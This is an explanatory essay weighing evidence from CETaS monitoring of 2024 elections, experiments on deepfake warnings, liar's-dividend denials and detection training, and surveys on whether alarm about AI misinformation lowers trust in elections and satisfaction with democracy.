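# Does fear of AI election interference itself damage trust in elections?

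## What the Turing Institute found in the 2024 elections

AI election interference is the use of artificial intelligence to mislead voters, keep them from voting or discredit a result. Its best-known tool is the deepfake, an image, recording or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. A deepfake is disinformation when people spread it to deceive. Misinformation is a broader term for false content, whether or not the person sharing it means to deceive.

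The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published three reports on AI election interference in 2024. More than two billion people in at least 50 countries were due to vote that year, according to the last report, as quoted in Computing's *AI-generated content amplified harmful narratives during global elections* (2024). CETaS found little evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed any result. It also warned that fear of interference could itself damage trust in elections and in information generally.

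The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *More than three-fourths of Americans fear abuses of artificial intelligence* (2024) describes an April 2024 poll of 1,020 US adults. The poll found that 78% expected abuses of AI to affect the presidential election, and about seven in ten thought most voters could not detect fake photos and video. In comments published by Elon University, the poll's director said that voters who knew the risk might handle political information more carefully, or that the worry might instead lower their trust in institutions and their willingness to take part.

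### Four routes to harm

AI fakes can harm an election in at least four ways, and each calls for different evidence. The simplest is deception, in which a voter believes a fake and thinks or votes differently because of it. The second is confusion, in which a voter cannot tell whether a clip is real and becomes less sure of what to trust. The third is alarm, which, unlike the first two, can affect voters who have never seen a deepfake. They hear from journalists, politicians and security officials that fakes are everywhere, and begin to doubt genuine recordings or the vote itself. The fourth is exploitation. Once enough people hold such doubts, someone can dismiss a genuine recording or tell followers that a real event is an AI creation.

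Only alarm and exploitation are about fear itself. They are second-order effects, meaning the harm comes from how people react to the threat of fakes and can happen even if nobody believes one.

One well-known form of exploitation is the liar's dividend, a term Chesney and Citron (2018) coined in *Deep Fakes* for the benefit a person gains by falsely calling true evidence against them fake. If a genuine video shows a politician accepting a bribe, people who know that convincing forgeries exist might believe the politician's denial, but people who have never heard of deepfakes would not. Chesney and Citron therefore write that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about the danger, which complicates efforts to protect voters by informing them.

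Two years later, Chesney and Citron went further in *All's Clear for Deepfakes* (2020), written with the computer scientist Hany Farid. They argued that growing awareness of deepfakes "is itself potentially harmful" because people may come to distrust all recordings, which liars may then exploit. Their example was Donald Trump, who had to defend his words on the *Access Hollywood* tape in 2016 and a year later tried to cast doubt on the recording. Few people had heard of deepfakes by then, so the tactic does not depend on AI, though AI may make it work better. These arguments rested on plausible cases, and experiments on the liar's dividend came later.

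### Three reports and their counts

CETaS worked mainly by collecting cases. Sam Stockwell, who led all three reports, described the approach to a House of Commons committee in January 2025. He says in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that for the British election the centre monitored "open-source literature", which in practice meant news investigations and other published material about uses of AI in the campaign.

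The May report, *AI-Enabled Influence Operations: The Threat to the UK General Election*, came out weeks before the British vote of 4 July. CETaS examined 112 national elections since January 2023 and found AI interference in 19 of them, according to TechInformed, a technology news site. It also compared the results with polling data and found no clear evidence of a significant difference. CETaS distinguished threats to a campaign, which aim to change how people vote, from threats to information, which confuse voters and damage the integrity of the outcome, and threats to infrastructure, such as phishing emails to election officials. It also observed that mainstream media often amplify the few known cases of misuse, which inflates public anxiety.

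For the September report, the researchers followed the British, French and European Parliament elections through June and July. IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024) reports that they confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and 11 in the other two elections combined. In Open Forum's *No anarchy in the UK* (2024), Stockwell wrote that most of the viral misleading AI content in Britain came from members of the public, many of whom said they were joking or trolling. Older methods played a larger part, above all networks of automated accounts that post thousands of comments to make a cause look popular. One Russian-linked operation used chatbots to slant real news stories, but its operators often left their instructions to the chatbot in the finished articles, which drew little engagement.

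The November report covered the US presidential election, where CETaS found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation. The fullest public account of the report is *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024), by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The cases included smears on candidates, bot accounts with links to Russia and China, invented celebrity endorsements, and parodies that lost their labels as people reposted them. This time CETaS also commissioned data on how three of the most prominent deepfakes had spread, including a parody of Kamala Harris and one showing a Secret Service agent smirking during the attempt on Trump's life.

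The number of fakes reported depends a good deal on who is counting. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites an international panel of scientists that found 215 instances of deepfake electoral disinformation across all 50 countries with competitive national elections in 2024. Yet Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, in *A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement*, gathered 231 deepfakes around the US election alone, between May and December. CETaS counted only cases that had gone viral, so a figure such as 16 is not an estimate of how many fakes existed. Those in private messages and small local races would be the easiest to miss.

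### Why CETaS saw no effect on results

Stockwell gave Parliament two reasons why there was no visible effect. AI-made falsehoods were few compared with other kinds, such as false statements by politicians and influencers. And the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them, so the fakes hardened partisan divisions and won over few undecided voters.

The US tracking data fit this. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the ten most influential accounts that shared the Harris parody all belonged to prominent right-leaning Americans who had shared misleading content before. The video's spread peaked after Elon Musk, who had already publicly backed Trump, reposted it. Presumably few of these accounts' followers were considering voting for Harris, although data on who shared a video cannot establish who watched it. Other observers also considered AI a minor problem. Jennifer Stromer-Galley,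 who studies digital campaigning at Syracuse University, called it "a red herring" in Tech Brew's *What happened to the AI election* (2024), because election information had larger problems.

Still, CETaS found no evidence of an effect, which does not show that there was none. Its comparison with polls could have missed one. Polls are off by a few points in ordinary elections, so the comparison would not detect a fake that shifted one voter in a hundred. A fake that shifted opinion early enough would move the last polls along with the result and leave no gap between them. Audiences who already agree are hard to persuade, but a deepfake could still affect whether they vote. CETaS also lacked the data it wanted. In *Lessons learned*, Stockwell (2025) asked for better access to social media platforms' records so that researchers could assess voter-targeting properly.

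In his evidence to Parliament, Stockwell said local and regional contests were at greater risk, since voters there may be more open-minded and fewer fact-checkers and security officials are watching. These are also the races where monitoring is least likely to catch a fake that influenced voters. Still, the 2024 record makes it unlikely that a deepfake caused a large swing in a national election, since one that moved millions of votes would probably have left traces in the polling, the sharing data or the press.

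One widely repeated figure seems to suggest the opposite. Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey in which 48% of US respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. The figure matches one from McAfee (2024), a security company with its own deepfake detector to promote, but McAfee's 48% is a share of a smaller group. McAfee found that 63% of Americans said they had seen a deepfake in the past 60 days, and 48% of that group said it had influenced whom they would vote for, which is about 30% of the whole sample. Fox Business' *Nearly 50% of voters said deepfakes had some influence on election decision* (2024) mentions the smaller group in its text but not in its headline.

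The 30% figure almost certainly does not measure changed votes. Anyone who tells a pollster that a deepfake influenced them believes it was a deepfake, so the answer is a poor measure of how many people were deceived. A voter who already disliked Harris and disliked her more after seeing a fake could truthfully say yes, which is the hardening of opinion that CETaS described. The survey is better evidence of worry, since 91% of Americans in the same research were concerned that AI disinformation could interfere with the public's view of candidates or even with results.

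### The claim about fear

Alexander Babuta, the director of CETaS, gave the sharpest version of the warning when the November report came out. In a statement that Stockwell reproduces, he said that malicious content and "the fear of election interference can be equally damaging to democracy", and that both can sow confusion about what is real. Babuta said that fear can do damage, but not how much it had done. He was also speaking of election interference in general, which includes hacking and foreign money as well as AI. He called the two equally damaging, though CETaS had not measured the damage from either.

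Elsewhere, the centre made this point with varying degrees of certainty. In June 2024, Stockwell and Babuta (2024) cautioned that "we shouldn't overplay the idea that our elections are no longer secure". Stockwell later reported fears that AI threats "and the hype that surrounds them" were eroding trust in the information environment, which does not separate the effect of the fakes from the effect of talk about them. He told Parliament that negative speculation about AI "could" damage confidence in the integrity of results. In the same document, he said more firmly that "overspeculation and hyperbole" about AI was already creating an environment in which conspiracy theories could thrive. CETaS therefore described damage to trust in elections as a risk, while claiming that conditions favourable to conspiracy theories were already developing. These statements are based on four kinds of observation.

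The most general finding is that some users said they could not tell whether election material was authentic. Stockwell attributed this to how realistic AI-made content is. If he is right, this confusion is a direct harm of the fakes and has little to do with alarm about them. He gave no figure for how many users were unsure, and people who comment under viral posts are not a representative sample of the electorate. Some of this doubt was healthy, because a person who wonders whether a deepfake is real is closer to the truth than one who believes it. Doubt becomes harmful when it spreads to genuine recordings. Stockwell wrote in Open Forum that early signs pointed to this erosion of trust as a longer-term trend.

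Mark Matlock's case relates more directly to fear of AI. Matlock stood for Reform UK in the London seat of Clapham and Brixton Hill and came fifth. Soon after the vote, social media users claimed that he did not exist. According to the fact-checking charity Full Fact, one post suggesting that his leaflet photograph looked AI-generated was shared almost 6,000 times, and a TikTok video questioning whether he was a real candidate was viewed more than 200,000 times. Matlock was real and had missed the count because he had pneumonia. Stockwell saw the episode as an example of what hyperbole about AI can do, and Matlock suffered abuse because of it.

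But other facts also encouraged the rumour. Matlock's photograph really was doctored. Willison, a software developer, quotes a *Private Eye* item that says the campaign image was AI-generated because there was no real picture of him in a tie of the party's turquoise. Matlock also lived about 100 miles from the constituency. The BBC's *Reform fake candidates conspiracy theories debunked* reports Reform's admission that, in its rush to fill places, it had recruited friends and relations of its staff, some of whom did no campaigning. In 2010 a suspicious voter might have called such a man a phantom candidate rather than an AI. Talk about deepfakes plausibly helped the 2024 rumour to spread, but a single case cannot show how much.

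In the United States, some viewers claimed that President Biden's televised address of 24 July 2024, in which he explained why he had left the race, was fake. CETaS recorded the claim, one version of which cited his supposedly unnatural skin colour. O'Rourke (2024), in *Now you see him?*, examined an Instagram post that offered a clip of Biden blinking oddly as proof. Someone had created the odd blink by slowing the footage and playing it forwards and backwards. Biden's phone call to a Harris campaign event two days before the address was also called fake. A video with more than 8.1 million views appeared to show a detection tool from the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs rating the call as very likely AI-generated. DW's *Fact check* (2024) ran the real audio through the same tool and got a 2% probability that it was AI-generated. The video's makers had tested a different clip.

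These are clear and rather elaborate instances of exploitation, since people fabricated evidence that genuine words were fake. The accusers were attacking someone else's words rather than escaping evidence against themselves, so this is not quite the liar's dividend. It is harder to say how far they depended on fear of AI. Rumours that Biden was gravely ill or dead were already going round, and the Instagram post offered "CGI or a mask" as the explanation, so its author plainly did not need AI as a reason for disbelief. The fake detector test is better evidence for the CETaS view, because it could persuade only people who already found it plausible that the White House would clone the president's voice.

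Among the ten most influential accounts that amplified the deepfake of the smirking Secret Service agent, three belonged to US news providers and one to a fact-checking organisation, according to Gilbert + Tobin. All four had clearly identified it as a deepfake, but their coverage still seems to have spread it further. CETaS drew a practical lesson about how to report such fakes. The finding shows that debunking can spread a fake to people who might never have seen it. It doesn't show whether fear of AI interference damages trust, because CETaS did not track how those people reacted to seeing the fake with a correction attached. Some may have learned to spot the next one, and others may have concluded that nothing online is reliable.

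CETaS's monitoring documented false accusations of fakery and public confusion in large democracies within a few months of each other, which is more evidence than Chesney and Citron had in 2018. CETaS did not ask voters before and after the campaigns how far they trusted the count, or recordings, so it could not detect a fall in trust. To blame a fall on fear, researchers would also need to compare people who had heard the warnings with similar people who had seen as many actual fakes but had not heard them. By April, 78% of Americans expected abuses of AI, so few voters in the 2024 campaign could have served as the group that had not heard the warnings.

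## Experiments on warnings, false denials and real recordings

An experiment can provide the comparison that the 2024 campaign could not, because researchers randomly assign some participants to read a warning just before watching a clip. Both groups will have heard much the same about deepfakes beforehand, so if they judge the clip differently, the extra warning is the likely cause.

### Warnings and belief in real videos

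Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, ran the most direct test of this kind. In 2020 they hired an actor to play a politician who wants a law making doctors try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. They filmed him giving a second, bland speech and used that footage to train a face-swapping model, which laid his face over the original recording. The real video and the deepfake had the same words, so viewers could judge whether a video was real only by how the picture looked.

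Each of the 1,396 participants watched one version of the video. Half of each group also saw a warning above it that computer scientists were increasingly worried about deepfakes, and that software could now convincingly make people appear to say things they never said. The warning did not suggest that this clip was fake. At the end of the survey, participants rated how far they agreed that a computer had doctored or faked the video, from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree).

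Among those who watched the deepfake, the warning raised the average suspicion rating by 0.5 points, from −0.4 to 0.1. Among those who watched the real video, it raised the rating by 0.73 points. The difference between the two increases could easily be chance, so the experiment does not establish that warnings increase suspicion of real videos more than of deepfakes. Unwarned viewers could not tell the two versions apart, and the experiment found that the warning produced no gain in discernment, the ability to tell real content from fake.

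One flaw was that people dropped out at uneven rates. Of those who saw the real video without a warning, 4.9% never finished the survey, compared with 1.8% of everyone else. Ternovski and his co-authors therefore calculated their margins of error using worst-case assumptions about the missing answers, and the effect of the warning was still much too large to be due to chance.

Viewers know nothing about an invented politician and have little reason to think anyone would fake a clip of him, so the researchers repeated the test with a real one. They used a 2002 debate clip in which Mitt Romney, a Republican then running for governor of Massachusetts, promises to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. They analyzed responses from 1,925 people who already knew he was a Republican and so might find the clip surprising. For ethical reasons, they did not use a deepfake of Romney. The warning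 raised suspicion of the genuine clip by 0.26 points.

| What participants saw | Disagreed that it was fake | Neither | Agreed that it was fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake of the actor, no warning | 43.7% | 32.1% | 24.2% |
| Deepfake of the actor, with warning | 25.7% | 38.9% | 35.4% |
| Real Romney clip, no warning | 29.9% | 45.9% | 24.2% |
| Real Romney clip, with warning | 24.8% | 40.6% | 34.6% |

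The doubt also changed what people believed about Romney. Warned participants were 14.1 percentage points less likely to say, correctly, that he had at some point supported women's access to abortion. The researchers had picked the clip because it clashed with his party's position, which made it easier to doubt. A warning would probably cause less doubt about a video of a politician saying what everyone expects.

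People who cannot tell a real video from a good forgery by looking can reasonably trust both videos a little less after learning that such forgeries exist. Whether the added doubt does more good than harm depends on how common fakes are. Suppose that 2 of every 100 political videos a voter sees are fake (an invented figure), and that a warning makes the voter 11 percentage points more likely to call any video fake, roughly the rise in the table.

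- Real videos newly doubted: 98 × 0.11, or about 11.
- Fakes newly caught: 2 × 0.11, or about 0.2.

With 2 fakes among 100 videos, the voter wrongly doubts 49 more real videos for each extra fake caught. A weaker warning would reduce both numbers but not change the ratio, which depends only on the mix of real and fake videos. If 20 of the 100 were fake, the ratio would be 4 to 1. This comparison treats both mistakes as equally bad. Believing a fake just before a vote may do more harm than doubting a genuine speech, but with 2 fakes in 100, it would have to do 49 times as much harm for the warning's benefit to equal its harm.

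A newer experiment found the same pattern with generative AI. In *Echoes of Doubt*, Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025) showed Canadian adults short videos on how people can use ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney to make political disinformation or art. The 897 participants then judged online news items. Those who had watched the videos called more of the news false. Signal detection analysis, which measures people's ability to tell true from false separately from their readiness to answer "false", showed no improvement in that ability.

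Not every warning has a strong effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment with political deepfakes in which media literacy warnings made almost no measurable difference. Ternovski and his colleagues limited their conclusion to the kind of alarmist message they had tested.

### Do false denials work?

A politician could exploit the doubt that a warning creates. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether politicians gain a liar's dividend by calling a true story fake. Between February 2021 and November 2022 they ran five experiments with 15,287 American adults. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. The experiments used four politicians, two from each party, none of whom was still in office. Some participants read about the scandal, and in two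 of the experiments others watched it on video.

Participants then saw either an invented response from the politician or no response. One response appealed to general uncertainty: "you can't know what's true these days with so much misinformation out there" (quoted in Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*). Another blamed political opponents and called on supporters to rally. The researchers then measured whether participants would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

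Both lies raised support for the politician when people read written reports. Across the experiments, the appeal to uncertainty raised support by 0.17 standard deviations compared with silence, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) In the first experiment, the share of readers who opposed the politician fell from about 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even supporters of the other party became slightly less opposed.

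False denials worked less well against video than against written reports. Only one of the four video tests found a gain, of 0.14 standard deviations, for the denial that attacked opponents in November 2022. The same denial had not worked in February 2021. Greater awareness of deepfakes might explain the difference, since the share of participants who had never heard of them fell from 22% to 8%. But the later experiment also followed the midterm elections, when partisan feeling was strong, and recruited participants from a different survey platform. The wording of the denials also differed, because politicians had to claim that somebody had forged a video but only had to call a written report false, which may be easier to believe.

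These results are weaker evidence about fear of AI than they appear. In another experiment, Schiff and colleagues compared the appeal to uncertainty with a plain denial that did not mention misinformation. The appeal earned 0.06 standard deviations more support, a small difference that could be due to chance. Politicians gained support by lying about written reports, but the same lies might have gained them nearly as much before anyone worried about deepfakes.

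The false claims did not reduce trust in the media compared with silence. They reduced it by 0.12 standard deviations compared with an apology, but a plain denial reduced it by almost as much. This is probably because an apology raises trust, since the politician confirms that the reporters were right. Trust was also low to begin with. In the groups that saw no response, 23% to 33% said they trusted the media.

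Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that Schiff and her colleagues had ruled out a liar's dividend for video too early, because half of the earlier clips were somewhat familiar to viewers and familiar material tends to seem truer. In early 2024 they ran a German-language online study with 182 people, most of them students. Each participant watched a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech, and was asked to imagine finding it on social media with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read a statement in which the politician either called the video a deepfake or apologised.

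Participants rated leadership ability much higher when the politicians falsely claimed the video was a deepfake than when the politicians apologised. On a seven-point scale, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 after the false claim, and 2.97 and 3.01 after the apology. Participants who read the false claim were also more inclined to think the video had been manipulated. Trust in the media did not differ between the groups.

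The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Schiff and her co-authors compared lying about a video with staying silent, while Grohmann and colleagues compared it with apologizing and had no silent group. Apologizing for being drunk at work means admitting it, which may itself have lowered the ratings. Grohmann and colleagues' own analysis supports this explanation, because belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings (0.20 of 1.22 points). Their participants also had no party loyalty to these politicians and could never vote for them. Grohmann's experiment shows that falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can make people doubt it, but it doesn't measure how much more a politician gains by doing so than by saying nothing.

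In *It's Nothing but a Deepfake!*, Hameleers and Marquart (2023) showed 788 Dutch adults a real video of Frans Timmermans, then a senior European Union politician, speaking about climate policy. Some participants then read an invented fact-check that called the video a deepfake, some read one that said it contained errors, and others saw no accusation. Both accusations made the video less credible, and the effect was still present three days later. Participants found the deepfake accusation less believable than the claim of errors, but it reduced the video's credibility about as much. Support for the climate policy did not change. The result is somewhat uncertain because two of the groups that had seen no accusation also differed significantly from each other in the first round.

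Some viewers doubt real videos even when no one has called them fake. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants often mistook genuine videos for deepfakes when the footage showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Party loyalty alone can motivate this doubt, and the existence of deepfakes lets viewers justify it.

### Can training improve discernment?

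A general warning gives people a reason to be suspicious but doesn't help them decide what to suspect. Training might do better by teaching them what to look for. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons on AI-made images. They recruited 1,200 Americans, then repeated the experiment with another 600. Each person judged five real images and ten fakes, either after a lesson or without one.

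| Lesson | Fakes spotted | Real images accepted | Fakes spotted (repeat) | Real images accepted (repeat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 68.5% | 83.3% |
| Written tips on common errors | 68.8% | 83.0% | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| The same tips with example images | 74.3% | 80.0% | 81.1% | 83.1% |
| A game of spotting errors | 65.7% | 81.4% | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 69.2% | 85.0% |
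| An explanation of how AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 71.8% | 80.2% |

Tips with example images worked best, raising detection of fakes by about 13 points both times. Acceptance of real images fell by at most four points, so people did get better at telling fake images from real ones. Explaining how the technology works, which is closer to what a news report does, did not reliably help.

Geissler and colleagues' data do not firmly support their conclusion that the lessons did not make people more sceptical of real images. The researchers tested whether any change in the acceptance of real images was smaller than five points, but the main experiment was inconclusive for every lesson. For the tips with example images, the results were compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine. In the repeat experiment, the game clearly lowered acceptance of real images.

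Even a small loss of accuracy on real images matters because real images are so common. If 2 in every 100 images are fake, as in the earlier illustration, a 13-point improvement in spotting fakes catches about one extra fake in every 400 images. A loss of only 0.3 points on the real images would cancel that out, and the experiment could not have detected so small a loss. Everyone in the experiment, including people who had no lesson, also knew that some of the images were fake, so it could not measure the doubt that comes from learning that fakes exist.

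Other training studies have mixed results. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, Rehman, Meier and colleagues (2025) taught some of their 184 participants to examine faces region by region for flaws. The trained participants caught more synthetic faces than the untrained ones, but also rejected more real faces. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, 297 people classified ten videos as real or fake, and those who had first watched a lesson analysing deepfakes were clearly more accurate. But overall accuracy can rise even if people believe fewer of the real videos, as long as they catch enough extra fakes.

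Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, found that warnings and an interactive game made political deepfakes less credible to participants. Because participants saw only deepfakes, the experiment cannot show whether they became better at telling real from fake or more distrustful in general.

The benefits may also be brief. In the main experiment by Geissler and her colleagues, no lesson had a significant effect after two weeks, although the tips with example images still helped when the experiment was repeated. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* mentions another method whose effect lasted at least 20 days.

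### From a clip to an election

Nearly all the participants took part online, and most saw one warning or denial moments before or after a single clip. Voters more often hear about deepfakes from the news and see a doubtful video weeks later. That delay might weaken the effect, but months of repeated coverage might strengthen it. The three-day follow-up in the Dutch experiment is some evidence that doubt about a particular video lasts, but participants there saw a direct accusation, not a general warning.

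Better fakes matter more for the training experiments than for the 2020 experiment. Viewers in 2020 already could not tell the face-swapped actor from the real one, so greater realism could hardly have made them worse at it. The training taught people to look for merged fingers, impossible reflections and garbled lettering, and *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, a review of earlier research, finds that detection becomes harder as such visible flaws disappear. People trained to look for flaws might then trust a flawless fake more than they should.

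The outcomes are also only loosely related to trust in elections. Participants rated whether a clip was real, whether a politician deserved support and whether they trusted the media. A person can wrongly doubt the Romney clip and still believe that officials count votes honestly. Media trust is the closest of these measures to trust in an institution, and false claims of fakery did not lower it in the experiments that compared such claims with silence.

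## Surveys and experiments on trust in democracy

Studies of people's attitudes to democracy test the CETaS warning more directly. Most measure satisfaction with democracy, meaning how well people think democracy works in their country. This differs from trust in a vote count, because a voter can believe that officials counted every ballot honestly and still be dissatisfied because other voters believed lies. Most of the studies also concern misinformation in general, and only a few cover AI.

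### Who worries, and about what

Worry about AI in elections was common well before the main votes of 2024. *The origin of public concerns over AI supercharging misinformation in the 2024* describes an August 2023 survey of 1,000 US adults, 83.4% of whom had some concern that people would use AI to spread election misinformation. People who had used tools such as ChatGPT were neither more nor less concerned than others. Concern rose with news consumption, particularly television, and the link was stronger among older adults. Watching television news may have made people more concerned, or concerned people may have watched more of it. *Don't Panic Yet* mentions a survey in eight countries, including Brazil, Japan and the UK, in which 84% of people were concerned about how AI is used.

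Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, analysed 3,333 news articles on AI in US elections and found that about 64% discussed deceptive uses, while fewer than 9% discussed ordinary uses such as drafting emails or choosing which voters to contact. They also surveyed 1,199 Americans in April 2024. Deepfakes attacking an opponent worried 72% of respondents, and fake social media posts from invented supporters worried 76%. But half were also worried about campaigns using AI to plan which doors volunteers should knock on. Some of the concern in these polls is therefore probably unease about AI itself rather than fear of being deceived.

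### From worry to dissatisfaction

Fear of misinformation could lower satisfaction with democracy even among people who have never seen a fake. If they hear that misinformation is common and assume it fools other voters, they may conclude that many votes rest on deception and that the election was not really fair, and so rate democracy lower. Communication researchers use the term "presumed influence" for how strongly a person believes a message sways other people.

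There is good evidence that people think others are easier to fool. Altay and Acerbi (2023), in *People Believe Misinformation Is a Threat Because They Assume Others Are Gullible*, surveyed about 300 people in Britain and 300 in the United States. On a seven-point scale, participants in both countries rated their own ability to recognise false news at 5.1 on average and that of their friends and family at 4.2. They rated people in general at 3.5 in Britain and 3.3 in the United States. Across the two countries, 77% thought that people in general were more vulnerable than they were themselves.

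Altay and Acerbi then compared five reasons people might consider misinformation dangerous, including dislike of new technology and a belief that the world is dangerous. The gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others was the strongest predictor in both countries. Its correlation with perceived danger was 0.28 in Britain and 0.30 in the United States, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Together, the five reasons explained only about a tenth of the differences in perceived danger. In a second pair of surveys, the most worried people were also the most willing to share alarmist headlines about misinformation, which could spread the worry further.

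These are correlations, so cause and effect could be reversed. Someone who reads that misinformation is swinging elections may conclude that other voters are gullible. The belief that others are more easily fooled than oneself is also sometimes correct, since some people are better than average at recognising false news.

In *The presumed influence of election misinformation on others reduces our own satisfaction*, Nisbet, Mortenson and Li (2021) examined whether believing that misinformation influences other people makes us less satisfied with democracy. They drew on procedural justice theory, which holds that people accept decisions they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. By this reasoning, a voter whose candidate loses can remain satisfied with democracy, but not if the winner's supporters seem to have been tricked.

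Researchers surveyed 2,474 Americans in March 2020 about how much they thought false news influenced them and other voters. To measure satisfaction, they averaged three answers: how democratic the person thought US politics was, how satisfied they were with the 2020 electoral process, and how satisfied they were with the way democracy was working. People who thought false news had more influence on others were less satisfied. Each additional standard deviation of presumed influence on others was associated with satisfaction 0.22 standard deviations lower, and the relationship was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

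A single survey cannot establish the claim in the paper's title that presumed influence "reduces" satisfaction, and Nisbet and his co-authors acknowledge that they cannot make strong claims about which causes which. Someone already unhappy with American democracy may explain its failures by deciding that other voters have been fooled.

### Following the same voters through an election

Mortenson and Nisbet next worked with R. Kelly Garrett on a study that combined a panel survey, which followed the same people over several months around the 2020 presidential election, with an experiment two years later. *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy*, from Northwestern's CCPP, the research centre where Nisbet is faculty director, summarises their 2026 article.

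The polling company YouGov surveyed the panel every three weeks from September 2020 to January 2021. Of the 1,400 people who answered the first survey, 672 completed all eight. Each time, they said how widespread misinformation had been in the election, how much it influenced other people, and how satisfied they were with how democracy was working. The researchers compared each person's answers over time, which removes the effect of traits that stayed constant, such as education or a lifelong distrust of politicians.

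Satisfaction fell when people came to believe that misinformation was more widespread or more influential. A one-point rise in perceived prevalence was associated with a 0.10-point fall in satisfaction, and a one-point rise in presumed influence on others with a 0.13-point fall. The association with presumed influence was strongest among liberals (a 0.25-point fall), weaker among moderates (0.09) and absent among conservatives.

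This is better evidence than the 2020 survey because a generally cynical temperament cannot explain it. Reverse causation still could, since a person whose satisfaction fell for another reason may have started to blame misinformation. Real events may also have changed both answers. During those months, Donald Trump and his allies falsely claimed that the election had been stolen, and many of his supporters believed them. A liberal who watched this had good reason to believe misinformation was more influential and to think less of American democracy. In that case the harm would come from actual misinformation, not from exaggerated fear of it.

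### Alarming and reassuring messages

An experiment can separate these possibilities. In October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections, Mortenson and her co-authors randomly assigned Americans to see one of four infographics or none. The infographics described online election misinformation as either widespread or rare, and as either influencing voters or not. The researchers analysed 2,177 people's answers to the same question about satisfaction with democracy.

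| What the infographic said about misinformation | Satisfaction compared with seeing no infographic | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Widespread and influential | −0.26 | 3.2% |
| Widespread but not influential | −0.26 | 2.7% |
| Rare but influential | −0.15 | 22.6% |
| Rare and not influential | −0.38 | 0.3% |

Both messages that called misinformation widespread lowered satisfaction, as the researchers had predicted. They had also predicted that the most reassuring message would raise it, but satisfaction was 0.38 points lower in that group, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. This counts against the claim that alarm causes the harm, because reassurance should then have raised satisfaction or at least not lowered it. The reassuring message's effect also has the strongest statistical support of the four. The researchers applied the usual 5% threshold to each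 comparison separately. If they had divided it by four to account for the number of comparisons, only that effect would have been statistically significant.

They offer three explanations, all of which they call speculative:

- People may have found the reassurance disheartening. If misinformation is not to blame for the state of American politics, something deeper must be wrong.
- They may have rejected the message. Participants rated the reassuring infographic as less credible than the other three, and annoyance at it may have affected their later answers.
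- After years of alarming news, any mention of misinformation may be enough to make people think badly of democracy.

A fourth explanation is that the researchers screened the groups differently. They assigned about 650 people to each group and removed anyone who failed an attention check. They also removed people who saw an infographic but failed a test of whether they had understood it. The published statistics imply that about 540 people remained in the group with no infographic, compared with an average of about 410 in the other groups. People who pass a comprehension test may follow politics more closely or differ in other ways, which could account for some of the gap in satisfaction. The researchers adjusted for age, gender and other basic characteristics, but not for everything that might matter.

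Comparisons among the four infographics are more reliable because everyone who saw one took a comprehension test. Satisfaction after the reassuring message did not differ significantly from satisfaction after any of the other three. The experiment provides some evidence that hearing about misinformation lowers satisfaction, but no evidence that alarming messages lower it more than reassuring ones.

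Another result fits poorly with the theory of presumed influence, which holds that elections seem unfair to people because they think other voters have been fooled. Participants who thought misinformation was widespread were less satisfied, but satisfaction had no clear relationship with how much they thought misinformation influenced other people. Perhaps people dislike being surrounded by falsehoods, whether or not anyone believes them.

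Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch had found a different result a few months earlier. In May 2022 they assigned 1,790 Americans to read an alarmist article about disinformation, a balanced one or nothing. Both articles cited the same studies on the dangers of disinformation, but the balanced one added research showing that disinformation had limited reach. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they were satisfied with the way democracy works in the United States.

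Compared with reading nothing, the alarmist article lowered satisfaction by 0.19 points, while the balanced article made no difference. The experimental evidence for this drop is weak. Its margin of error runs from 0.01 to 0.37 points, and Jungherr and Rauchfleisch ask for further research on whether the result is robust. The abstract of their paper mentions only a separate correlation, that people who saw disinformation as a greater threat were less satisfied.

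The results for the balanced article also cast doubt on the idea that perceived threat affects satisfaction. The alarmist article raised perceived threat by only 0.17 points, probably because it was already high, at 5.6 out of 7 among people who read nothing. The balanced article lowered it by 0.81 points. If a rise of 0.17 cut satisfaction by 0.19, a fall nearly five times as large should have raised satisfaction by about 0.9 points, but satisfaction rose by only 0.003. Alarm may lower satisfaction more easily than reassurance restores it, or the small fall in satisfaction after the alarmist article may have been due to chance.

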